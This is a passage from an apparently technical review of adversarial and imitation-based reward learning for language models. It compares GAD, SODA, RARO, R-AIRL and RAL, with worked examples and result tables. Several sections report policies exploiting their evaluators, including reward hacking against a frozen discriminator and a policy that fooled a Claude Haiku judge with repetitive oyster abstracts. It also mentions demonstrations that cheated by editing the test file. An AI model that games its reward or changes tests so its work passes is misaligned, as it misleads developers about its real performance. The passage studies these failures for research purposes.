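| B (bad) | 0.45 | −2.30 | −3.81 | −0.49 | −1.78 |

Adding the older negatives to the pool fixes the forgetting. B again scores well below G2, so the update now pushes strongly against B and only slightly against G2. The pool doesn't fix the mislabeling, though. G2 is as good as G1 but still scores 3.69 lower, because every G2 is a negative in the evaluator's data. Good answers make up 55% of the negatives in this mixture.

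The improvement is also temporary. If the policy kept answering as in round 2, the first-round answers would drop out of a pool like Ma and colleagues' after 16 steps, and the scores would return to −2.08 and −2.30.

### When older negatives reduce the error

Ma and colleagues give a condition under which the pool makes the evaluator more accurate. They measure accuracy against the ideal score for the policy's current answers, the log density ratio, and ignore any constant added to all answers to a prompt. An evaluator's expected squared error is its variance, meaning how much its scores would change if training were repeated with different random samples, plus the square of its bias, meaning how far its average scores are from the ideal:

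error without the pool = variance without the pool

error with the pool = variance with the pool + bias²

The first line has no bias term because they assume that training on fresh negatives gives the ideal score on average. They also assume that the pool lowers the variance by more than the bias² it adds, and the conclusion follows. They didn't measure either quantity, so the condition explains how a pool could help but doesn't show that it does.

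In the three-answer example, the pool's bias², weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, is about 0.40, so by this standard the pool helps only if it lowers the variance by more than 0.40. But this bias separated B from G2. It counts as an error because the ideal score for round 2 is almost as low for G2 as for B. A developer who wants good answers would want this bias even if the variance stayed the same.

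A second result requires fewer assumptions. The evaluator's total loss is at least half of its loss on the pooled comparisons, because they make up half of the data. The evaluator therefore can't reach a low loss while scoring recent failures too high, as long as those failures are still in the pool.

### What the pool changed in practice

Ma and colleagues trained two policies with and without the pool, using the same GPT-5 Chat answers. Three judges scored the results on four sets of prompts. Each figure is an average over the four sets.

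| Policy | Judge | Fine-tuning only | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

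The pool raised the average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points. For the Qwen policy, adding the pool helped more than replacing fine-tuning with GAD, according to two of the three judges. Scores were higher with the pool in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and prompt set. Ma and colleagues point out that these aren't independent tests, because they share prompts, reference answers and grading instructions. They also trained each version with only three random seeds, too few to estimate the uncertainty precisely.

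They also tracked how often the evaluator scored GPT-5 Chat's answer above a new answer by the policy. A rate below 50% means that the evaluator usually scores the policy's answer higher, which can mean that the policy has found an exploit. The rate fell below 50% six times in 748 updates without the pool and once with it. The lowest rate was 41% without the pool and 46% with it, while the average was nearly the same, at 89% and 90%. These figures come from a single run of each version. The policies differed too, so the smoother curve with the pool could partly reflect a policy whose answers were easier to tell from GPT-5 Chat's. Ma and colleagues don't report whether the evaluator scored GPT-5 Chat's answers higher because of their quality or their style.

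A robotics experiment shows why the evaluator's accuracy is weak evidence of a useful reward. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a robot policy to put objects on a plate, using a fixed bank of data from a better policy as positives. One evaluator reached nearly 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, but the robot's success rate was 25.4%, compared with 26.2% before training. Holding accuracy to 70–80% didn't help, nor did reusing negatives from the last four batches along with other changes. When they kept the same evaluator design but raised the policy's learning rate, success reached 68.8%, and later 76.6% with more updates per batch. The runs differed in several settings, so they don't isolate the cause.

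Ma and colleagues compared the two final evaluators on the same answers, eight for each of 128 prompts. The two evaluators' rankings of the answers to each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80. The pool therefore changed which answers the evaluator preferred, though this doesn't show that the new rankings were better or that they caused the gains.

### How fresh the negatives need to be

The pool's negatives are at most 16 steps old, whereas *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only answers that the policy wrote before any training. It samples one for each prompt, pairs it with GPT-5 Chat's answer and never updates the pairs.

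SODA has no separate evaluator. After fine-tuning on GPT-5 Chat's answers, it applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which puts the policy's own probabilities into the pairwise loss:

s(y) = β × log(policy's probability of y / fine-tuned model's probability of y)

Lowering the loss makes GPT-5 Chat's answer more likely relative to the old one, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model. On four policies and four sets of prompts, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of the 16 combinations, by 0.9 points on average. SODA took about 4 hours and GAD took 40 on the same hardware.

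Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, though. SODA fine-tuned for three passes and GAD for one, and at test time SODA always chose the most likely next word, whereas GAD sampled at random. SODA's 0.9-point lead suggests that a policy can do about as well without fresh negatives, but because of these differences it doesn't show that SODA is better.

Their tests of other negatives, which they ran themselves, are more informative. The table shows scores on the LMSYS prompts.

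| Source of negatives | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| New answers from the policy at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| New answers from the policy at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Untrained model from the other family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o mini | 47.7 | 46.9 |

Negatives from the policy itself worked best, but newer ones worked less well, and the latest sample worked worst. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the improved policy's answers no longer being clearly inferior to GPT-5 Chat's. False negatives would produce this pattern, but it could also occur if the answers were still worse by so little that the policy learned less from the comparison. Someone would have to judge the new answers to distinguish between these causes.

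A fixed set of negatives led to reward hacking in Chi and colleagues' frozen-evaluator test but apparently not in SODA, probably because the policies learn differently. With GRPO, the policy keeps writing new answers, and the frozen evaluator rewards whichever ones exploit its errors. SODA's policy never receives a reward for a new answer, so training doesn't push it toward such exploits. It also gets no correction for mistakes that first appear during training.

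SODA depends on the untrained policy being clearly worse than the teacher. Chen and colleagues expect this condition to fail for much larger policies, such as those with 72 billion parameters or more, but it might fail at smaller sizes too. In Chi and colleagues' tests, Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.0 before training, close to GPT-5 Chat's 51.7. Chen and colleagues list the 14-billion-parameter model in their setup but report no SODA result for it.

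### A pool that keeps everything

A developer could also keep every answer from the run. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this for reward models that learn from preferences. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons, trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only those from the latest round or a fixed-size sample drawn from every round, but the compute needed to train it grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

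Their labels came from a much larger reward model, used in place of human judges, that compared two of the policy's own answers. A good answer could therefore win in any round, and each round added mostly correct data. In GAD, the policy's answer loses every comparison, whatever its quality.

With GAD's labels, keeping everything has a different advantage: the early negatives are more likely to be bad. Suppose that the share of good answers rose steadily from 0% to 100% over the 748 steps. At the end, the share of false negatives would be:

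| Negatives | False negatives at the end |
|---|---|
| Latest answers only | 100% |
| Half latest, half from the last 16 steps | More than 99% |
| Half latest, half from the whole run | 75% |
| Answers from before training | 0% |

With the pairwise loss, a growing pool wouldn't shift the scores, but early failures would make up a shrinking share of it. If the policy in the three-answer example behaved as in round 1 for one round and as in round 2 for nine, and each batch were drawn half from the latest answers and half from the whole history, B would score only 0.57 below G2. Reserving half of every batch for first-round answers would keep B 2.30 below G2 however long training continued, but G2 would still score 3.69 below G1.

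## Learning to reason from expert answers: source or quality?

GAD barely improved accuracy on competition mathematics, where its evaluator had to score each answer without working through the problem. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) has the evaluator reason in writing before it judges. Its method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), uses only questions and expert answers to train a policy to reason, without a program to check answers or examples of the expert's reasoning.

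Fine-tuning makes poor use of such data. The probability that the policy gives the expert's answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many to add up. Cai and colleagues learn a reward r instead. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for that reward gives answer a to question q with a probability proportional to

reference model's probability of a × e^(r(a, q) / β)

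They look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's answers most likely. The gradient for improving the reward turns out to be

(1/β) × [mean gradient of r over expert answers − mean gradient of r over policy answers]

Training therefore raises the reward of whatever the expert wrote and lowers the reward of whatever the policy wrote. GAIL and GAD also label examples by source in this way.

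### One model in two roles

In RARO, a single language model acts as both the policy and the evaluator, which Cai and colleagues call the critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it reads the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and names the better answer or declares a tie. It doesn't see the reasoning behind either answer. GRPO trains both roles together, with these rewards:

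| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

Half of the critic's comparisons use the policy's latest answers, and the other half use answers from a replay pool that keeps every earlier one. Because the critic and the policy share a model, a training step takes only 15% to 32% longer than one with an exact answer checker, although RARO also needs more steps.

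### What a tie means

The tie verdict lets the critic avoid calling an equally good answer worse. If the policy's answer is identical to the expert's, a critic without the tie option has to guess, so the correct answer earns 1 or 0 at random. With the tie option, the correct answer earns 0.6 every time, and a wrong answer that the critic recognizes earns 0.

But the critic's reward depends on the source of the answers. The reward for a tie is 0.55, so the critic does best by choosing an answer whenever it assigns more than a 55% probability to the expert having written it. A policy answer as good as the expert's gets a tie only if the critic can't identify it as the policy's.

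In round 2 of the three-answer example, the policy gives the good answer G2 80% of the time, while experts give it 10% of the time and prefer the equally good G1. When a critic that has learned these frequencies compares a G1 with a G2, it can assign a 98.6% probability that the expert wrote the G1. The table compares this critic with one that judges only quality and rates G1 and G2 equally. Each reward is averaged over the expert answers that the policy's answer might be compared with.

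| | Critic that detects the source | Critic that judges quality |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's reward for G1 (good, common among experts) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Policy's reward for G2 (good, rare among experts) | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Policy's reward for B (bad) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Critic's own average reward | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The critic that judges quality would give the policy the right rewards, but training favors the critic that detects the source.

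The critic has little chance to learn such habits on mathematics. Cai and colleagues use only the final result, such as π, as the expert's answer for DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 problems. A correct policy answer is then usually identical to the expert's, so the critic can't tell them apart by style. In Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24, correct answers can differ but are only a few symbols long. The critic's instructions for both tasks also ask which answer is correct, so it starts out judging quality.

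### Results on mathematics and poetry

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The table shows accuracy on test problems, with a verifiable reward as the yardstick.

| Task | Parameters | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
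| DeepMath | 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO achieved 94% of the improvement from training with a verifiable reward on Countdown, but only 55% to 60% of it on DeepMath. The critic can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, but checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. Part of RARO's shortfall therefore probably comes from the critic's limited ability rather than from the labels.

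For a task whose answers can't be checked exactly, they used about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each poem, and the original poem served as the expert's answer. GPT-5 also judged the results, and chose the 7-billion-parameter policy's poem over the original 25.0% of the time after RARO and 5.9% after fine-tuning. The smaller models reached 7.8% and 17.2% with RARO.

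Another test helps show whether the critic learned to recognize quality or source. Cai and colleagues had the policy write several answers to each question and the critic choose one in a knockout tournament. Since the policy wrote all the answers, knowing how experts write helps the critic only if the answers that sound more like an expert's also tend to be better.

| Parameters | DeepMath accuracy, single answer | DeepMath accuracy, tournament winner | Poetry win rate, single poem | Poetry win rate, tournament winner |
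|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 41.3% | 53.6% | 7.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 billion | 49.1% | 57.9% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| 7 billion | 57.5% | 68.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The critic clearly recognized better answers on DeepMath. It had some of this ability before RARO training, since a tournament also raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter model from 44.2% to 50.8%. On poetry, the tournament made almost no difference for two of the three models. This could be because the critic had learned to recognize human poems, or because the policy's poems were all about equally good.

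### What happens without each part

Cai and colleagues also removed one part of RARO at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie verdict | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay pool | 35.4% |

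Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the two smallest drops could be due to chance. The three largest drops bring accuracy down to roughly the level of fine-tuning, which scored 35.7%.

Without the replay pool, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the policy cycling through a fixed set of tricks, returning to each one after the critic had forgotten it. Eventually the critic failed, labeling every comparison a tie.

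The critic that gave verdicts without reasoning also ended up calling everything a tie. This is an easy result to reach because a critic that can't tell the answers apart earns 0.55 by declaring a tie and only 0.5 on average by guessing. If it always declares a tie, every policy answer earns 0.6, and GRPO has no reward differences to train the policy on.

Even in the full method, about 70% of the critic's verdicts were ties after 150 steps. The finished policy solved only 41% of the test problems. Unless it was far more accurate on its training problems, many of these ties must have been between a right answer and a wrong one that the critic couldn't tell apart. Changing the critic's tie reward from 0.52 to 0.60, or the policy's from 0.2 to 0.6, moved validation accuracy by less than two points.

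On poetry, the policy's and critic's rewards swung up and down even with the replay pool. Poem quality on validation prompts also swung, though it rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open whether these swings reflect harmful instability or a task with many equally good styles. The three-answer example suggests that the two explanations can be connected, because a good style that experts rarely use loses its reward once the policy adopts it. The tie verdict also offers less protection on this task, because Cai and colleagues set the critic's reward for a tie to 0.5, no more than it could earn by guessing.

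### Recognizing the source without ranking the answers

Longer answers give an evaluator more clues about who wrote them, but recognizing the source is a different skill from ranking one policy's answers. Wiliński and colleagues measured both. They trained their eight-feature evaluators, one for adult users and one for children, to tell GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS-20B. On new prompts, the AUC was 0.83 for the adult evaluator and 0.91 for the child evaluator. They then used the evaluators to choose the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers. A judge preferred the chosen answer to a random one in only 58.2% of decided comparisons, where 50% would mean no benefit. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

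### Labeling answers by agreement with the expert

Another way to deal with source shortcuts is to change the labels. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar do this in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning, and sorts the data as follows:

- **Positives:** the expert's demonstrations, and policy outputs whose final answer matches the expert's.
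- **Negatives:** policy outputs whose final answer differs from the expert's, and damaged copies of the demonstrations.

For arithmetic problems, a program damages the copies by changing a number, flipping a sign, or swapping the final answer with an intermediate result. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT writes plausible reasoning that leads to each wrong option.

Suppose there are 100 demonstrations, 100 damaged copies and 100 policy outputs, 40 of which agree with the expert. The table shows how well the source predicts the label.

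| Labeling | Share of expert-style text labeled good | Share of policy-style text labeled good |
|---|---|---|
| By source | 100% | 0% |
| By answer agreement | 100% | 40% |
| By answer agreement, with damaged copies | 50% | 40% |

With the last method, an evaluator that relies on style alone does little better than guessing. But the balance changes as the policy improves. If 90 of its 100 outputs agreed with the expert, policy-style text would be good more often than expert-style text.

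Fanconi and colleagues tested these changes with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Labeling by source gave a policy that solved 31% of the problems, and labeling by answer agreement raised this to 56%. The correlation between the reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

Adding damaged copies left the policy's accuracy at 56% to 58%, but it made the evaluator better at ranking answers. With all types of damage included, the reward's correlation with correctness was 0.54, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The gain from choosing the best of 16 answers grew from 8 to 18 percentage points.

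This is the clearest measurement of how much source labels hurt performance on text, because only the labels changed between the first two versions. However, it comes from one small model on one task, and checking the final answer adds information as well as removing a shortcut.

The next table compares R-AIRL with fine-tuning and with an exact check of the final answer. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and MedReason has medical exam questions. The R-AIRL figures are for the version that scores each output once, at the end.

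| Dataset | Policy | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Exact answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
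| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, with large gains only on GSM8K. The exact check beat R-AIRL in all nine. Answer agreement is also a check against a known answer, so a developer who can compare final answers could use that comparison directly as the reward. These results suggest that doing so would work better for training the policy.

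The learned evaluator is more useful when there is no expert answer to compare against. It can rank several answers to a new question, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 tests. It can also point to the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best evaluator, the drop was within seven tokens of the change 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. But the evaluator was trained on the same kinds of changes, so the test doesn't show how well it finds other errors.

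### Errors that answer agreement lets through

Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can miss hidden errors and penalize reasoning that is partly right. An output that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as a positive. The risk is greater with multiple-choice questions, because a policy that guesses among four options agrees with a correct expert a quarter of the time. An output that reasons well but slips in the last line counts as a negative.

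The second error does more damage when the evaluator scores every token, because the correct steps before the slip also get negative labels. That version of R-AIRL was less stable. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% with it, compared with 85.8% when the evaluator scored only the end. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the evaluator misjudging individual tokens, which makes the policy's reward noisy.

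Answer agreement also requires a final answer that a program can compare. Two good poems or pieces of advice almost never match, so R-AIRL would label nearly all of the policy's outputs as bad on such tasks, which are also where RARO's critic was least stable.

### Choosing a model for each side of the comparison

In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) keep source labels but change which models supply the text. They call their setting alignment from demonstrations. When the demonstrations come from a human or a stronger model, a reward model can learn shortcuts that identify the source, such as a preference for certain verbs.

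Their solution leaves the demonstrations out of the evaluator's data. They fine-tune a copy of the policy on the demonstrations, then use that copy's answers as positives and the original model's answers as negatives. Both sides come from nearly the same model, so most of the remaining differences are things that fine-tuning taught it. They compared three pairings:

| Positives | Negatives | Difference in writing between the sides |
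|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Original model | High |
| Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model | Higher, relative to the difference in quality |
| Fine-tuned model | Original model | Low |

The second pairing is where GAD's adversarial stage starts, although GAD keeps updating its evaluator.

Sun and van der Schaar tested the pairings on two tasks, using GPT-4's answers as demonstrations. They trained GPT-2 to give harmless answers and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to give helpful ones. Each evaluator then chose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, and reward models trained by others scored the choices. The third pairing gave the best results on both tasks, even though its positives were imitations of GPT-4's answers rather than the originals.

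They then had GPT-4 compare the answers chosen by this evaluator with two alternatives:

| Task | Compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Fine-tuned model alone | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Harmless | Choices of a reward model trained on preferences | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Helpful | Fine-tuned model alone | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Helpful | Choices of a reward model trained on preferences | 32% | 30% | 38% |

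Sun and van der Schaar trained their evaluator without preference labels, and it was about as useful as one trained with them. But the policies were small even for 2024. Fine-tuning also teaches a model some of GPT-4's phrasing along with its strengths, so the pairing removes only the differences that the policy can't learn to imitate.

Like *SODA*, the pairing avoids most false negatives by taking all its negatives from the model before any training.

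### When the policy surpasses the expert

If the evaluator is trained on source labels, fixed expert answers limit the policy once it can do better than the expert, because the evaluator can use any improvement on the expert's answer to tell that the answer came from the policy.

RARO rewards its critic for identifying the expert's answer, whichever answer is better. If the policy writes a better poem than the human poet, the critic still earns 1 for choosing the human's poem, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for choosing the policy's. The critic is told to judge which poem is better, so it might choose the policy's at first, but it would learn through training to choose the weaker one.

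Cai and colleagues' experiments didn't reach this point. Poems from their best policy lost to the originals three times out of four. In mathematics, a policy can only match a correct final answer, but it can still find better reasoning than the expert's, because the critic isn't given the reasoning.

The accuracy of the expert's final answers limits how well R-AIRL can work. Suppose the expert is right on 95% of the questions and the policy becomes right on all of them. Then 5% of the policy's outputs are correct but labeled wrong, compared with 100% under source labels. On those questions, repeating the expert's mistake would be counted as correct. On the other 95%, the policy can reason in any way that leads to the right answer.

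Sun and van der Schaar's evaluator learns what changed between the original model and the fine-tuned one. It gives higher scores to answers that go further in the same direction, with no fixed upper limit, so the highest-scoring answers may go beyond the demonstrations. This helps if fine-tuning mainly made the answers more helpful. But if fine-tuning also made them longer, the evaluator may score even longer answers higher, and because it is frozen, nothing corrects this. The risk is lower when choosing among a limited number of answers than when training a policy against the evaluator.

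The fine-tuned GPT-2 scored higher than GPT-4's demonstrations on harmlessness, even before the evaluator chose among its answers. But GPT-4 had refused or filtered some of the harmful test questions, which may have affected its score. The fine-tuned model's helpfulness score stayed below that of the demonstrations.

A ceiling can also be useful. Wiliński and colleagues compared two policies, one trained to resemble the demonstrations and one trained to maximize the helpfulness and harmlessness scores that their evaluator uses as features. Both started from a fine-tuned model, and the table shows how often each beat the model from before fine-tuning.

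| Policy | Resemble the demonstrations | Maximize the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 61.8% | 75.9% |

For Qwen, maximizing the scores gave worse results than fine-tuning alone, which won 79.0% of comparisons. The demonstrations kept the policy from over-optimizing an imperfect score. For Gemma, resembling the demonstrations limited the policy's performance.

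Where an exact checker exists, a developer can ensure that human answers limit only the policy's style. Damani and colleagues use the checker to determine whether an answer is correct, and train their evaluator with human answers as positives and only policy outputs that pass the checker as negatives. Labeling correct answers as negatives would be a serious error if the evaluator had to measure correctness, but it measures only how closely an answer resembles human work. The policy can therefore become more accurate than the people it learned from, but it receives less reward for a correct answer that no person would have written.

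## Reinforced Adversarial Learning: larger judges and the reward for resemblance

In RARO, one model is both policy and critic, so the two are always the same size. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues at Edison Scientific (2026) use separate models and make the evaluator, which they call the judge, up to 19 times the policy's size. The judge supplies the entire reward. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), needs only prompts and reference answers, which serve as the positives.

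### How the judge sets the reward

The policy reasons about a prompt and then gives an answer. The judge sees the prompt and the answer, but not the reasoning, and outputs A for a reference or B for a policy output. The reward is the probability that the judge assigns to A. Answers in the wrong format get zero reward and are left out of the judge's training data. The judge trains on the logistic loss, and each policy answer in the batch comes with the reference for the same prompt, which keeps the two classes roughly balanced. GRPO then updates the policy.

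If the judge recognized every policy answer, it would score them all near zero, and GRPO would have little but noise to learn from. RAL guards against this with an update gate, which tracks a running average of the judge's accuracy on each new batch before the judge trains on it. While the average is above a threshold (0.90 for multiplication and 0.75 for the other tasks), the judge skips its updates, for at most 20 or 50 steps in a row. The drawback is that the gate lets the judge train at every step when its accuracy is low, which is also when the policy's answers are hardest to tell from references and the negatives are most likely to be good.

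The hardest experiment, on grant abstracts, has two further safeguards. A replay pool holds the policy's answers from the last 500 steps and supplies a third of the judge's negatives. The pool that Ma and colleagues added to GAD reached back only 16 steps. RAL also keeps a second copy of the judge to compute the rewards. After each step, this copy's weights move 0.5% of the way toward the weights of the judge being trained, so they need about 140 steps to cover half the distance. This smooths out sudden changes in the reward but delays the response to a new exploit.

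### Accuracy by size of judge

Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, and they used that check only to measure the results. The policy had to multiply two four-digit numbers, solve Countdown puzzles by editing a Python file, or work out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The table shows the share of 800 test problems solved, except in the Countdown column, which shows average reward. In that column, a well-formed answer that fails may count as 0.2.

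| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of policy (parameters) | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Verifiable reward × judge of the policy's size | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge of the policy's size | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) |

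With a judge the same size as the policy, RAL scored 8 and 14 points below the verifiable reward on the first two tasks. A larger judge closed both gaps. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with small judges stopped improving or got worse, while training with a 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifiable reward.

RAL's small leads on these two tasks mean less. They are within the margins of error, which are about two points for each score. A test of 800 problems would produce margins of that size even if training runs didn't vary. Bou and colleagues also report the best test score from each run, and they trained RAL for longer than the baselines, which gave it more chances at a high score.

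On chemical formulas, however, fine-tuning solved 94.5% of the problems, 13 percentage points more than RAL with its largest judge. Fine-tuning teaches the policy to write the answer without reasoning. A small model can hardly multiply four-digit numbers that way, but an 8-billion-parameter model can apparently learn to count atoms. RAL therefore helps most when a task needs reasoning that the references leave out. If the policy can imitate the references directly, fine-tuning takes less compute and may work better.

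RAL beat the verifiable reward on formulas. Bou and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, which is what an exact check gives when every answer is wrong. A judge still scores some wrong answers above others, and they found more groups with unequal rewards under RAL. But their explanation can't account for why multiplying the exact check by a judge's score also beat the check alone, by 10 points. That product is zero for every wrong answer too. Results may vary that much between runs.

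### Why false negatives do little harm in arithmetic

A multiplication problem has one right answer, so a correct policy answer is identical to the reference. As with the robot success classifiers, balanced batches limit the damage from labeling correct answers as negatives. When the policy is right 95% of the time, an ideal judge still gives the right product a score of 0.51 and every wrong one a score of 0. By then nearly all the negatives are correct answers, but the right answer always ranks first. Most Countdown puzzles have several right answers, so false negatives can do more harm there. Throughout training, the judge could tell the policy's answers from the references, which GPT-5.5 had written.

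The judges scored wrong products higher when they were closer to the correct one, whereas an ideal judge would score all wrong products equally. This is probably because the judges have to answer without reasoning and can only estimate the product. The estimate makes the reward more informative than an exact check, at least while the policy makes many mistakes.

The judges also had information beyond the references. Their instructions for multiplication describe a reference as an "exact-product reference", and those for Countdown-Code list the rules that a valid solution follows. A 32-billion-parameter judge is also better at arithmetic before training than a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, so part of the gain may come from transferring the larger model's ability to the smaller one. The baselines for these tasks don't include a frozen judge of the same size prompted only to decide whether each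 answer is right, which would help measure this effect.

### Whether surface cues wear out

Bou and colleagues expect a judge to start with easy cues such as length and word choice. Once the policy has copied those, they no longer distinguish its outputs from the references, and the judge has to find deeper differences. The density ratio shows how this could work. Suppose 90% of the references open conventionally and 60% state a hypothesis, compared with 10% and 30% of the policy's outputs, and the two features are independent. The last column shows the ideal judge's scores after the policy has learned to use the conventional opening 90% of the time.

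| Features of the output | Score at first | Score after the policy copies the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional opening and hypothesis | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Conventional opening only | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.36 |

At first the opening matters far more than the hypothesis. Later it makes no difference, and only the hypothesis raises the score.

The same arithmetic applies to features that nobody wants. If 30% of the references contain a typing error and 1% of the policy's outputs do, an output with an error scores 0.97 based on that feature alone. Once the policy matches the references on a feature, the judge's score depends on the remaining differences, which need not be deeper or more useful than the earlier ones.

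The three exact tasks can't test the claim, because a number or a formula has almost no style. Damani and colleagues' experiments with longer outputs do test it, and the results are less encouraging. When their evaluator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories kept rising and falling. On a bug-fixing task, training on the evaluator's score alone taught a 7-billion-parameter policy to make small edits, as human programmers do, but didn't make its fixes any more accurate. Damani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations show editing style directly and correctness only indirectly.

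The evaluator's score alone barely improved accuracy on Countdown-Code either, although RAL reached 0.718 on a version of that task with a judge the same size as the policy. The two experiments differ in several ways. A tenth of Damani and colleagues' demonstrations cheated by changing the test file, and RAL's judge had the rules in its instructions. Damani and colleagues also trained for one pass through the data, or about 117 updates, whereas RAL with its largest judge took about 4,000 steps to overtake the verifiable reward. Easy cues may take that long to stop being useful, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training time.

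### One theme in 125 of 128 abstracts

Bou and colleagues next used 5,000 abstracts of biomedical papers as references. The prompt asked an 8-billion-parameter policy for a plausible research abstract without naming a field. With a 14-billion-parameter judge that was trained alongside it, the policy came to write almost only biomedical abstracts. It had therefore learned the topic from the reward alone. The variety of its abstracts, measured by the distance between their embeddings, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

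For comparison, Bou and colleagues trained the same policy against a frozen judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave Haiku a real abstract and a generated one and asked it to pick the real one, with instructions that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end of training 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Haiku accepted these abstracts as real during training, but it mostly answered no when the researchers asked it separately whether such abstracts were clearly biomedical.

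A judge that kept training would soon have penalized this. Even if 1% of the references had been about oysters and microplastics, an ideal judge would have given a policy that wrote about them 98% of the time a reward of only 0.01 for each such abstract. But Haiku differed from RAL's judge in other ways besides being frozen. It had never trained on the references, it compared two abstracts at a time, and it gave a reward of either 0 or 1. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can exploit a prompted judge, but Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator is a better test of the effect of freezing.

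### Grant abstracts that pass for real ones

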